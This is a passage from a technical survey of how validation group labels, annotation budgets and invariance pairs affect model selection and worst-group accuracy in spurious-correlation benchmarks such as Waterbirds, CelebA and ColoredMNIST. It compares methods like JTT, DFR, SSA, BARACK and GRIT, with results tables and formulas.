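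| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

The selection rule changes the ranking as well as the scores. Learning from Failure beats CVaR DRO on both datasets with worst-group tuning but loses on both with average tuning. On Waterbirds, JTT's lead over CVaR DRO shrinks from 10.8 points to 0.5. A reader who wants to know which of these methods works best without any group labels would get the wrong answer from the usual table.

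Tuning for average accuracy typically led to a weaker penalty on large parameters and longer training. Both let a model memorize its few minority examples, which barely lowers average accuracy.

Idrissi and colleagues repeated the test with seven methods and averaged the results over four datasets:

| Method | Group labels in training | Hyperparameters | Selected by worst-group accuracy | Selected by average accuracy | Drop |
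|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 4 | 73.5% | 57.9% | 15.6 |
| JTT | No | 6 | 74.1% | 54.4% | 19.7 |
| Class reweighting | No | 4 | 76.2% | 63.1% | 13.1 |
| Class subsampling | No | 4 | 69.6% | 45.2% | 24.4 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 4 | 78.4% | 61.2% | 17.2 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 4 | 78.8% | 68.4% | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 5 | 80.5% | 65.6% | 14.9 |

Their conclusion that group labels matter most for model selection rests on these numbers. Without any group labels, ERM scores 57.9%. Using the labels only for validation raises the score by 15.6 points, while using them only for training raises it by at most 10.5 points, with group subsampling. The training-only case is somewhat artificial, since a developer who has group labels for the whole training set could set some of those images aside for validation.

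A method with more hyperparameters should gain more from validation group labels. Each additional hyperparameter adds candidate models, and adding candidates cannot lower the best validation score. For instance, JTT with λ = 1 is ERM, so JTT should do at least as well as ERM given a large enough validation set and a thorough search. When selection uses average accuracy, the extra candidates give a developer more ways to end up with a model that fails on the smallest group. The drops for JTT and ERM fit this explanation, and JTT does worse than ERM without validation group labels.

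But the number of hyperparameters predicts the drop poorly. Class subsampling and group subsampling both have four, yet they have the largest and smallest drops in the table. The variation in worst-group accuracy among candidates with similar average accuracy matters more. This variation is small for group subsampling, which loses only 1.5 points when the developer may choose only weakly regularized models, while ERM loses 9.4 and group reweighting 12.0. Methods that used group labels in training were also generally less sensitive to their settings. On CivilComments, the five best settings for class reweighting ranged from 52.6% to 68.3%, while the five best for group reweighting ranged only from 71.4% to 72.0%.

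### Worst-class accuracy as a substitute

The drops above are measured against average accuracy, which is a bad rule for this purpose. Yang and colleagues looked for a better rule that needs no group labels. They trained over 10,000 models in three settings: with group labels in both training and validation, in validation only, and in neither. Each algorithm got 16 random hyperparameter trials on each dataset. When validation had no group labels, they selected by worst-class accuracy:

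WCA(f) = min over y of acc(f, y)

Here acc(f, y) is the accuracy of f on validation examples with class label y. Every developer already has these class labels. With this rule, removing the group labels from validation lowered worst-group accuracy by less than 2 points on average.

They also compared several rules for deciding when to stop training. The table shows how far each rule fell short of stopping at the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy, both averaged over six datasets and separately for two of them. CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays.

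| Stopping rule | Six datasets | CelebA | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | −1.8 | −5.0 | −0.4 |
| Highest average accuracy over classes | −2.7 | −4.4 | −1.3 |
| Smallest accuracy difference between classes | −2.7 | −6.1 | −1.9 |
| Highest overall accuracy | −15.0 | −18.6 | −30.9 |

The 15-point drop from using overall accuracy is close to what Idrissi and colleagues found for ERM, so the two benchmarks agree. They differ in what they replace the group labels with. Choosing the model with validation group labels improves the result by about 15 points over choosing it by overall accuracy, but by about 2 points over the best rule that uses only class labels.

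Worst-class accuracy works when the worst group belongs to a class that the model often gets wrong. In CelebA, blond people are the rare class, and blond men are the rare group within it, making up only 182 of the 3,056 blond people in the validation set. A model that got every blond man wrong and every blond woman right would therefore still have 94% accuracy on the blond class. This may be why worst-class accuracy does worse on CelebA than on the other five datasets.

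Waterbirds is easier because its validation set has 133 waterbirds on each background. Accuracy on the waterbird class therefore equals the average of the two group accuracies, so the mistakes a model makes by relying on the background show up in it. A developer can use this without seeing any group labels, but someone had to know the groups to build such a validation set. Liu and colleagues consider a group-balanced validation set a form of the same assumption as explicit group labels.

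Selecting a model by worst-class accuracy can fail on ColoredMNIST. In both classes, colour agrees with the label more often than shape does in the pooled training environments, so the rule would select a colour classifier. The impossibility result of Lin and colleagues also covers any selection rule that uses only pooled inputs and class labels. The small loss that Yang and colleagues measured therefore depends on their datasets, many of which have unequal classes.

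Their results also show that, on average, JTT and Learning from Failure have little or no advantage over ERM when nobody has group labels. Averaged over 12 datasets, ERM scored 59.9%, JTT 60.1% and Learning from Failure 52.9%. Sampling equally from each class scored 64.3%. On CelebA, JTT was 9.3 points behind ERM.

### Choosing a model for an unseen environment

In domain generalization, the developer has no validation data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz studied selection under this restriction with DomainBed, their testbed for such algorithms. The 2021 version of their paper compares fourteen algorithms on seven datasets and involved training 58,000 models. For each algorithm and each held-out environment, they drew 20 random hyperparameter settings and applied three selection rules:

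- Training-domain validation sets aside 20% of each training environment and picks the setting with the highest accuracy on those images. It assumes that the test environment resembles the training ones.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains one model for each training environment, leaving that environment out and testing on it. It picks the setting with the best average and retrains on all the training environments. It assumes that training and test environments come from a common distribution over environments.
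- Oracle selection picks the setting with the highest accuracy on a validation sample from the test environment.

They limited the oracle to one query per setting, at the last checkpoint, for a total of 20 queries. This rules out early stopping. They tried limiting the size of the oracle's sample instead, but the results varied too much. Oracle results can be too high because the rule uses the test distribution, but they can also be too low because the query limit leaves fewer candidates to choose from.

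The paper recommends that whoever proposes an algorithm specify how to select its hyperparameters, since an algorithm without a selection method is incomplete. It also recommends that researchers who use oracle selection say so and state how they limited access to the test environment. Both recommendations reflect the view that selection always involves an assumption about how test data relate to training data, so it is part of the learning problem and not just a detail of the experiment.

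ColoredMNIST shows how much the choice of rule can matter. In the table, the VREx algorithm penalizes differences in loss between environments, CORAL matches the averages and covariances of features across environments, and ARM gives the classifier a learned summary of the environment as an extra input. Scores are averages over the three possible test environments.

| Algorithm | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
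|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.5% | 36.7% | 57.8% |
| IRM | 52.0% | 40.3% | 67.7% |
| VREx | 51.8% | 36.9% | 67.0% |
| Group DRO | 52.1% | 36.8% | 61.1% |
| CORAL | 51.5% | 39.7% | 58.6% |
| ARM | 56.2% | 36.8% | 63.2% |

IRM beats ERM by half a point under training-domain validation and by 9.9 points under oracle selection. Nearly all of the increase comes from the environment where colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time. There, IRM scores 10.2% and ERM 10.0% under training-domain validation, compared with 58.5% and 28.7% under oracle selection.

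Training-domain validation fails when the reversed environment is the test environment because colour is a reliable cue in all the validation data, so the rule discards any setting for which IRM has learned to use shape. An invariance penalty may produce a good model among the 20 candidates, but the developer cannot recognize it.

Leave-one-domain-out validation does even worse, for a different reason. When the test environment is the one where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, the two training environments have opposite colour correlations, and each validation model trains on only one of them. A colour rule learned in one gets 10% or 20% accuracy in the other, so a model that has learned nothing scores higher, at 50%. ERM's final scores on the two easier test environments were 50.0% and 50.1%, which suggests that this validation method did select settings that produce models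 that have learned nothing.

Averaged over all seven datasets, the selection rule mattered more than the algorithm for most methods. ERM scored 66.6% with training-domain validation, 63.2% with leave-one-domain-out and 68.7% with the oracle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point under any of the three rules. In their table, this holds for training-domain validation and the oracle, but CORAL leads ERM by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out. They report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant.

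The poor showing of leave-one-domain-out validation is open to dispute. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, argue that it is the better rule, because accuracy on new images from known environments overestimates accuracy in new environments. They prove a bound on the expected loss in a new environment. One of its terms is

3 √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

where n is the number of training environments and 1 − 2δ is the confidence with which the bound holds. This term does not shrink as the number of images grows, so a model can overfit to the environments themselves, and the developer should regularize more strongly than accuracy on known environments would suggest. In their experiments with linear models on pretrained features, selection by held-out environments gave the best results.

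The bound gives a reason for stronger regularization, but it is too loose to be useful at this scale because, with three training environments and δ = 0.05, the term above is about 2.4, while the loss cannot exceed 1. The dispute also depends partly on ColoredMNIST, which accounts for more than three-fifths of ERM's 3.4-point average drop under leave-one-domain-out in DomainBed. Its reversed environment is hard to regard as a draw from the distribution that produced the other two. A benchmark with many similar hospitals or cameras would suit leave-one-domain-out validation better.

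### Building a better validation set without group labels

Some methods follow the first DomainBed recommendation and specify their own selection rule. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, use environment labels to remove the spurious correlation from the validation data. They train a network to predict an image's environment from its class label and a learned representation of the image. Once the class label is known, the features that help with this prediction are those whose relation to the label differs between environments, such as colour in ColoredMNIST. They then pair each validation image with the image that has the most similar representation but a different class label, and add both to a new validation set. A red digit with one label is thus paired with a red digit with the other label, so colour no longer predicts the label.

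The method scored 71.2% on average on ColoredMNIST and 69.7% in the reversed environment without using any test data. That is better than IRM with oracle selection and close to the 75% that a perfect shape classifier would reach. The method also balances its training batches in the same way, so selection alone does not explain the result. Still, the result shows that environment labels can achieve more than the low scores obtained under training-domain validation.

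Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, do without environment labels too. They start from a network pretrained by self-supervised learning, which learns features from images without class labels. On top of the frozen features they train a linear classifier to predict the class. They expect this simple classifier to rely on the spurious attribute, so they treat its prediction b as a stand-in for that attribute. The prediction divides the validation set into cells S(y, b), each containing the images with class label y and prediction b. With K classes, the selection score is

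score(f) = (1/K²) Σ over y and b of acc(f, S(y, b))

For tasks with few classes, such as Waterbirds and CelebA, the lowest cell accuracy replaces the average. On Waterbirds, a waterbird that the simple classifier misclassifies as a landbird is probably on land, so the cell containing these images approximates the smallest group.

The simple classifier must not fit the data too well. If it fitted perfectly, b would always equal y, every image would fall in a cell where they agree, and the score would be ordinary accuracy again. Tsirigotis and colleagues therefore prefer a linear classifier on self-supervised features to a network trained entirely on class labels. On a version of the CIFAR10 dataset with corrupted images, the correlation between the selection score and test accuracy was 0.82 with the linear classifier and 0.69 with the fully supervised network.

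The full method, uLA, uses the same predictions in training to adjust the model's outputs for how often each class occurs with each value of b. LC, which appears in the table for comparison, trains two models together so that one corrects the other's bias. The scores are worst-group accuracies.

| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels in validation | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
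| Group DRO | Yes | Yes | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| LC | No | Yes | 90.5% | 88.1% |
| JTT | No | Yes | 86.0% | 81.1% |
| MaskTune | No | No | 86.4% | 78.0% |
| uLA | No | No | 86.1% | 86.5% |

MaskTune hides parts of the input during a second round of training and does no validation. Without group labels for validation, uLA matches JTT on Waterbirds and beats it on CelebA, but it scores lower than LC. These scores do not isolate the effect of the selection rule, because the methods also differ in training and, on CelebA, in pretraining. uLA still depends on a simple classifier learning the spurious attribute rather than the stable one, which does not happen in a dataset like MCOLOR.

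### Whether a small labelled validation set is a fair assumption

Researchers who select models with group labels can argue that the practice requires few labels. The standard validation sets are two to ten times smaller than the training sets, and Liu and colleagues found that JTT needs only part of them. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, 119 images, its worst-group accuracy was 86.9%, as good as with the whole set. With a twentieth, it fell to 76.0%, probably because each waterbird group then has only six or seven images, so a single mistake changes the group's accuracy by about 15 points. On CelebA, a twentieth was still 993 images, and JTT scored 82.2%. Measuring worst-group accuracy already requires some examples with group labels, so labelling a few more for validation may add little work.

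Tsirigotis and colleagues object that the whole family of methods that train without group labels still depends on them, because these methods use the labels to choose the model. Liu and colleagues concede much of this. They write that even a small labelled set requires the developer to be aware of the spurious correlation and to define the groups accordingly, which may be difficult in real applications. Labelling 119 backgrounds takes little time, but only someone who already suspects a spurious correlation with the background would think of doing it, and that person could also use the labels for training.

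Both sides can be right because they have different users in mind. A hospital that knows its scanners cause trouble can easily label a few hundred images by scanner, so it can realistically use JTT with worst-group selection. It should compare JTT with ERM tuned on the same images, which did almost as well in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments. A developer who doesn't know what the model might be relying on needs results obtained without any group labels. Under those conditions, Yang and colleagues found almost no average difference between JTT and ERM.

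A table can serve both users if it states separately whether each method had group labels in training and in validation, as the table by Tsirigotis and colleagues does. Filling in those columns takes care. Their table lists ERM scores of 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA as using no group labels in training or validation. The same scores, with the same average accuracies, appear in the JTT paper, where Liu and colleagues state that they tuned every method on worst-group validation accuracy, which requires group labels.

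## How many labels are used and where they are spent

A developer who has group labels for a validation set can use them to choose among trained models, as with JTT, or can train on them. One test of any method that needs labelled validation data is therefore whether it beats a simple method that trains on those same labels. If it doesn't, a developer who has the labels should use the simple method. The test is fair only if both methods have the same annotation budget, which is the total number of extra labels a method may use for training and validation.

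### Training on the validation labels

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is simple enough to serve as the comparison. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network with ERM, discarded its last layer and fitted a new one to held-out images, with an equal number from each group. If φ(x) stands for the features that the rest of the network computes from image x, the new layer is

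Ŵ = arg min over W of (1/|B|) Σ_{i in B} ℓ(Wφ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ‖W‖₁

where B is the balanced set. The penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute weights, encourages the layer to ignore irrelevant features. For Waterbirds, a balanced set holds at most 532 images (4 × 133). To use more of the data, Kirichenko and colleagues drew ten balanced sets at random and averaged the resulting weights.

Retraining one layer is enough only if ERM has learned to recognize the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by putting the test birds on a plain grey background. The worst-group accuracy of an ERM model rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a model trained on grey backgrounds. A model whose training data had no birds on the "wrong" background improved from 38.4% to 94%. ERM had therefore learned what the birds look like but gave the background too much weight in the last layer, and a few hundred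 labels can correct that weighting.

Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) uses a small number of group labels to predict the rest. The procedure of Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Spread Spurious Attribute*, has three steps:

1. Split the labelled images in two. Train a network on one part to predict the spurious attribute, such as the background, and check it on the other part.
2. During this training, add images without group labels. Whenever the network is confident about one of them, treat its prediction as correct.
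3. Predict the attribute for every training image, then run group DRO on the predicted groups. Use the labelled images again to choose the hyperparameters.

Step 2 can go wrong when one group is rare, because the network becomes confident about the common groups sooner. Nam and colleagues saw this on CelebA when they had 993 group labels and only four blond men to train the predictor on. With one confidence threshold for all groups, blond men made up 0.68% of the images that passed. Using separate thresholds to let through similar numbers from every group raised the predictor's accuracy on blond men from 67.8% to 75.7%.

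The table compares the worst-group accuracies of DFR and SSA with those of two methods that use the same validation labels only for selection. Correct-n-Contrast (CnC) looks for likely minority examples much as JTT does, then trains the network to represent images of the same class similarly.

| Method | Use of validation group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
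| JTT | Selection | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| CnC | Selection | 88.5% | 88.8% | – | 68.9% |
| SSA | Training and selection | 89.0% | 89.8% | 76.6% | 69.9% |
| DFR | Training and selection | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO, with labels for the whole training set too | Selection | 89.2% | 88.5% | 76.6% | 69.1% |

JTT scores lower than DFR on all four datasets, although by less than a point on CivilComments. CnC scores half a point higher than DFR on CelebA. SSA does about as well as group DRO trained with true group labels for the whole training set. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that anyone who has group-labelled data should train on it and not just tune with it.

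### One budget, two ways to spend it

Suppose two developers each get the 1,199 Waterbirds validation images with group labels. One trains with JTT and uses all the labels for model selection. The other uses DFR, retraining the last layer on half of the images and choosing λ on the other half.

| | JTT | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images for training | 0 | 600 |
| Labelled images for selection | 1,199 | 599 |
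| Smallest group in the selection set | 133 images | About 66 images |
| Standard error of that group's accuracy, if the true value is 90% | 2.6 points | 3.7 points |
| Published worst-group accuracy | 86.7% | 92.9% |

The standard errors come from √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the accuracy and n the number of images. DFR measures accuracy on the smallest group less precisely, but this is acceptable because its only hyperparameter to tune is λ, while JTT has several. After λ is chosen, DFR retrains on the full validation set, so every label contributes to the final model. The budget is still 1,199 labels because a reused label is counted only once.

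The two developers have equal numbers of group labels, but the comparison is still uneven because DFR trains on validation images that JTT never trains on. Experiments in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) help separate the value of the images from the value of their group labels. The researchers set aside half of each validation set and retrained the last layer on that half in several ways. Class-balanced retraining samples the classes equally often and needs no group labels. Even selection needs none, because the researchers fixed the hyperparameters in advance. In the first row of the table, ERM trains the whole network on the training set plus the held-out half.

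| Use of the held-out half | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM | No | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Last layer, no balancing | No | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Last layer, class-balanced | No | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Last layer, group-balanced (DFR) | Yes | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

On Waterbirds, DFR does no better than class-balanced retraining, so the group labels on the retraining images added nothing. The images helped because their backgrounds were balanced. Adding them to the training set raised ordinary ERM from 72.4% to 81.6%. JTT's 6.2-point deficit in the worked example is therefore poor evidence about the best use of group labels.

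The group labels added 13.3 points on CelebA, whose validation set is as skewed as its training set. They added 6.1 points on MultiNLI, where class balancing cannot help because the classes are already equal in size, and only 1.4 points on CivilComments.

The first and third rows show that the same images and class labels can help by very different amounts depending on where a developer uses them. On CivilComments, reserving the held-out half for the last layer gave 19 points more than training the whole network on everything. LaBonte and colleagues then held out 5% of the ordinary training set for class-balanced retraining of the last layer, without using any validation data. Compared with class-balanced ERM on the full training set, worst-group accuracy rose from 66.3% to 74.1% on CelebA and from 60.2% to 80.7% on CivilComments. It fell from 67.4% to 64.4% on MultiNLI and hardly changed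 on Waterbirds, where the held-out images no longer had balanced backgrounds. LaBonte and colleagues leave open why this works when both parts of the data are equally skewed.

The last layer seems to need examples that the rest of the network was not trained on. On CivilComments, class-balanced retraining scored 77.9% with held-out data and 61.9% with data already used for ERM. Memorization during ERM is a likely reason, because the features of memorized examples are not representative of new ones. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022) bases its method, CROIS, on this idea. CROIS uses some of the group-labelled examples to retrain the last layer with group DRO and the rest to choose the final model. If most of the training set has group labels, one setting determines what fraction to reserve for the last layer, and the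 remaining examples are used for ERM without their group labels.

### Clean labels in text classification

The same problem arises in weakly supervised learning, where researchers label the training data with inexpensive sources such as keyword rules. Many of these weak labels are wrong, and the methods try to learn despite the errors. Researchers usually select the models on validation data with clean labels, meaning correct ones from human annotators, even though the methods appear to need only weak labels.

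Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, tested five such methods on eight English text datasets, using the same pretrained language model throughout. The validation sets ranged from 178 to 12,000 examples. They first checked whether the methods work without clean labels. For each method they calculated the relative gain over the weak labels themselves,

G = (P_method − P_weak) / P_weak

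where P_weak is the score of the labelling rules when applied directly to the test data. With clean validation labels, every method had a positive average gain. With weakly labelled validation data, the gains nearly disappeared, and the selected models were no better than models with random hyperparameters.

Zhu and colleagues then trained directly on the clean validation labels and ignored the weakly labelled data. This beat all the weakly supervised methods in almost every case. To find out how many clean labels are needed for this, they gave progressively smaller samples to both direct fine-tuning and COSINE, one of the best weakly supervised methods. COSINE used each sample for selection, while fine-tuning trained on all of it with fixed hyperparameters and a fixed number of steps, so both methods used the same number of clean labels.

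| Task | Dataset | Clean labels at which fine-tuning overtakes COSINE |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying texts | IMDb, Yelp, TREC | 10 per class |
| Classifying texts | AGNews | 20 per class, with one fine-tuning variant |
| Classifying relations between entities | SemEval, ChemProt | Often 10 to 20 per class |
| Finding names | CoNLL-03 | 50 sentences, the smallest sample tried |
| Finding names | OntoNotes | 400 sentences |

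On IMDb, training on 20 correctly labelled film reviews (10 per class) gave better results than training on 20,000 weakly labelled ones and using the same 20 for model selection. With fewer than five correct labels per class, the weak-supervision method COSINE did better than training on the correct labels directly, which suggests that very small sets of correct labels can be more useful for selection than for training.

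A developer can also fine-tune on the weak labels and then on the clean ones. Even with five clean labels per class, this simple procedure did as well as or better than COSINE and another advanced method that were also fine-tuned on the clean labels. With 50 per class, adding weak supervision improved on clean data alone by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets. Zhu and colleagues note that weak labels also take skilled work, because the people writing the rules must know both the language and how to program.

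These results depend on a strong pretrained model, and all the datasets are in English. Zhu and colleagues expect weak supervision to do better in languages without such models. They recommend that papers state how a method's selection depends on clean data and how many clean labels a simple method would need to reach the same score.

### Accuracy at different label counts

Answering that question requires plotting accuracy against the number of labels, because the gap between two methods can change with that number. With all 1,199 Waterbirds validation labels, SSA leads JTT by 2.3 points, but with a twentieth of them it leads by 11.1 points (87.1% against 76.0%). On CelebA, the lead instead shrinks from 8.7 points to 4.5. Reporting only the full-set result also overstates how many labels SSA needs, since it reached 88.9% with a tenth of the Waterbirds labels, only 0.1 points less than with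 all of them.

Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *BARACK*, measured how performance changes with the number of group labels, counting those used for validation as well as training. Like SSA, BARACK trains a classifier to predict the missing group labels and then runs group DRO. Its basic version trains that classifier only on examples with group labels. At every point on the curve, BARACK had the same number of labels per group for training and validation. They compared it with running group DRO on the labelled examples alone, which is the simple method here.

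| Labels per group, in each of training and validation | Total labels | Waterbirds, group DRO on labelled examples | Waterbirds, BARACK | CelebA, group DRO on labelled examples | CelebA, BARACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 76.4% | 83.0% | 56.9% | 81.1% |
| 16 | 128 | 83.9% | 86.9% | 75.5% | 83.0% |
| 32 | 256 | 86.9% | 89.6% | 76.6% | 83.8% |
| 64 | 512 | – | – | 79.0% | 84.3% |

In the same study, JTT had group labels for the entire validation set, which meant 1,199 labels on Waterbirds and 19,867 on CelebA. It scored 88.0% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA. To overtake it, BARACK needed 256 labels on Waterbirds and 64 on CelebA. If the results had included BARACK only at 128 labels, it would have ranked behind JTT on Waterbirds but ahead on CelebA.

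The curves also show how many labels each method needs to reach a given accuracy. On Waterbirds, group DRO trained on the labelled examples reaches 86.9% with 256 labels, and BARACK reaches it with 128, so predicting the missing group labels halves the number needed. On CelebA, BARACK does better with 64 labels than group DRO on the labelled examples does with 512. Curves can also show how reliable a method is. The standard deviation of BARACK's Waterbirds score fell from 5.9 points with 8 labels per group to 0.9 with 32. With 8 per group, the result depends heavily on which images have labels.

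Theory gives only a rough idea of the shape of the curve. Sohoni and colleagues proved that, with high probability, BARACK's worst-group loss exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most

Õ( r/q + 1/√(qn) )

where r bounds the group classifier's error rate on every group, q is the share of the rarest group, n is the number of training examples and Õ hides constants and logarithms. If m random examples have group labels, and a perfect group classifier is possible, the bound becomes Õ(1/(q√m)), so four times as many labels halve it. But the corresponding bound for group DRO on the labelled examples alone is Õ(1/√(qm)), which is smaller, even though BARACK did better in every experiment. Sohoni and colleagues suggest that BARACK's group classifier makes nearly random errors, which do less harm than the worst case. In most settings, randomly flipping true group labels at the same error rates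 gave similar results.

BARACK may still not beat DFR with the same number of labels. LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layer on 368 CelebA images, 92 from each group, and reached 88.7%. BARACK reached 84.3% with 512 labels. The two studies trained their networks separately, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Labels also differ in how useful they are, which a label count doesn't measure. LaBonte and colleagues kept the total at 368 labels but replaced some blond men with blond women. Worst-group accuracy was 88.7% with 92 blond men, 83.7% with 46 and 78.2% with 23. In weakly supervised learning, clean labels are most useful when some contradict the weak ones. Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy dropped substantially when more than 70% of the clean labels agreed with the weak labels.

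Finding useful examples can require labeling many others. Sohoni and colleagues could pick 32 waterbirds on land because the dataset's annotations already identified them. An annotator working through the training set's waterbirds in random order would label about 625 before finding 32 on land, and about 637 landbirds before finding 32 on water. That is about 1,260 labels for training alone, more than the 1,199 that JTT had. A more efficient search, such as one that starts with images an ERM model gets wrong, would need fewer labels, but BARACK's Waterbirds result requires at least 256.

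When very few labels are available, the best way to use them seems to change. Another method by LaBonte and colleagues, SELF, compares the final ERM model with an earlier checkpoint and picks the held-out images on which their predictions differ most. It then obtains class labels for those images, as few as 20, and fine-tunes the last layer on them. SELF uses group labels only to choose its hyperparameters. Using half the validation set for that choice, it scored 93.0% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA.

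LaBonte and colleagues then reduced the group labels to 1%, which left 6 images for Waterbirds and 99 for CelebA. SELF kept more of its accuracy than DFR, which had to train on the few labels it received. Six images are too few to measure worst-group accuracy with any precision, so SELF probably does reasonably well with most of the settings tried. The 1% doesn't include the class labels that SELF requests. A fair curve would include them and start with class-balanced retraining at zero group labels.

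### When the group labels come from a tool

All these experiments used datasets that already had group labels. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, asked what happens when a developer has to find the groups first. They compared five methods for correcting image classifiers, four of which need group labels: DFR, group DRO and two methods that make a model less sensitive to the internal features representing the spurious attribute. They ran these four once with true group labels and once with labels from SpRAy (Spectral Relevance Analysis). SpRAy produces a heatmap of the pixels that influenced each prediction and clusters the heatmaps, so an annotator can label a whole cluster at once.

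Delzer and Bender also limited the labels where other studies have plenty. Their training and validation sets were small, and both had an extremely strong spurious correlation, which they expect in fields such as medical imaging. They found that SpRAy had trouble with complex features and very small groups. Model selection was also unreliable because the validation sets had so few minority examples. Correct group labels would not solve that problem, since they add no minority images.

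Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), the only one of the five methods that needs no group labels, was the most consistently effective. It alters training images just enough to flip the model's prediction and adds the altered images to the training data. This requires a model that can generate such images, which the other four methods don't have, so CFKD's first place does not mean that it did more with less information. Bender is also the first author of the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD, so a replication by another team would make the ranking more convincing.

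## Curated pairs of examples

An annotation budget can also go towards invariance pairs. Unlike a group label, which describes one example, an invariance pair links two examples that should get the same prediction. A few hundred pairs can be enough to stop a model from using a spurious attribute. Invariance pairs also make methods harder to compare, because two sets with the same number of pairs can contain very different amounts of information.

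### What a learner can get from a pair

Suppose a classifier scores a digit as w_s·s + w_c·c, where s is the digit's shape and c is its colour, each equal to 1 or −1. A pair of images showing the same digit in red and in green has the features (1, 1) and (1, −1). The two scores differ by 2w_c, so they are equal only if w_c is zero. Requiring equal scores on this one pair is enough to make the score independent of colour, and neither image needs a class label.

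Pairs therefore supply information that pooled data lack. In the example by Lin and colleagues, pooled data cannot show whether shape or colour is the stable cue, but a pair with one digit in two colours shows that it is shape. However, someone had to know that colour was irrelevant to make that pair, and that person could instead have turned every image grey. The number of pairs can therefore understate how much a developer knew.

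Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*, distinguish several levels of such knowledge. A developer who can write down the invariance exactly can build it into the model, as chemists do with the symmetries of molecules. An expert who knows which features are irrelevant, but cannot express them mathematically, can edit images to make pairs. A developer who knows only that two microscopes should give equivalent images can make pairs by photographing the same specimens with both, without identifying how the microscopes differ. Pairs are probably most useful in this last case, because there is no obvious equivalent of turning the images grey. Bai and colleagues think robustness is likely to be infeasible without any knowledge of this kind.

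### Penalty or projection

Most methods use pairs in one of two ways. Let φ(x) be the features that a network computes from an input x, and let δⱼ = φ(xⱼ) − φ(xⱼ′) be the difference between the two members of pair j. A consistency penalty discourages the classifier from giving them different scores:

minimize over W and b: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(Wφ(xᵢ) + b, yᵢ) + (λ/k) Σⱼ ‖Wδⱼ‖²

Here W and b are the weights and biases of the last layer, n is the number of labelled examples, and k is the number of pairs. The hyperparameter λ sets the strength of the penalty.

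The alternative is to find the directions along which pairs differ and remove them from the features before training the classifier. Bai and colleagues first called their version Noisy Counterfactual Matching, and the October 2026 version of their paper calls it GRIT. It computes the matrix

M = (1/k) Σⱼ δⱼδⱼᵀ

and takes its r leading eigenvectors, which are the directions in which the pairs differ most. With these as the columns of a matrix U, every feature vector z becomes

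z − UUᵀz

both in training and at test time. The hyperparameter is r, the number of directions to remove.

In the digit example, the penalty adds 4λw_c² to the loss, so w_c shrinks towards zero but doesn't quite reach it. The projection deletes the colour feature. With perfect pairs, a strong penalty and a projection have almost the same effect.

Real pairs also differ in ways nobody intended, such as lighting or image compression. If this noise has variance σ² in every direction, it adds σ² times the identity matrix to M on average. The penalty then shrinks useful weights along with spurious ones, and collecting more pairs does not prevent this. GRIT changes only r directions, but if it estimates them badly, it removes some useful information and keeps some of the spurious attribute. So which method works better depends on the pairs.

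### Invariance Pair Guidance

Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025), in *Invariance Pair Guidance*, use pairs to train a whole network. Their method, IPG, makes two updates at each training step. The first update uses a batch of pairs. For each image, IPG computes a matrix R = diag(z)Wᵀ, which contains the contribution of every feature to every class score, and it reduces the average distance between the two matrices of a pair:

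L_A = (1/k) Σⱼ ‖Rⱼ − Rⱼ′‖

A second term keeps images of different classes at least a set distance apart. Without it, a network could make all pairs match by treating every image alike. This term uses the class labels of the paired images.

The second update uses an ordinary batch of training data. Before making it, IPG checks the share of pairs whose members have different predicted classes. If the share is at or above a threshold τ, IPG rescales the ordinary update to a fraction α of the correction's size, so the correction dominates. Below the threshold, the ordinary update can be up to twice as large as the correction.

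The table gives the main results, with worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds-100 and CelebA. In Waterbirds-100, every training image shows either a waterbird on a water background or a landbird on a land background. Fishr matches gradient variance across environments, and GALS uses language descriptions to guide which part of an image the model relies on.

| Dataset | Method | Extra information in training | Accuracy |
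|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | IPG | 1,208 pairs | 72.8% |
| ColoredMNIST | Noisy Counterfactual Matching | Pairs | 69.3% |
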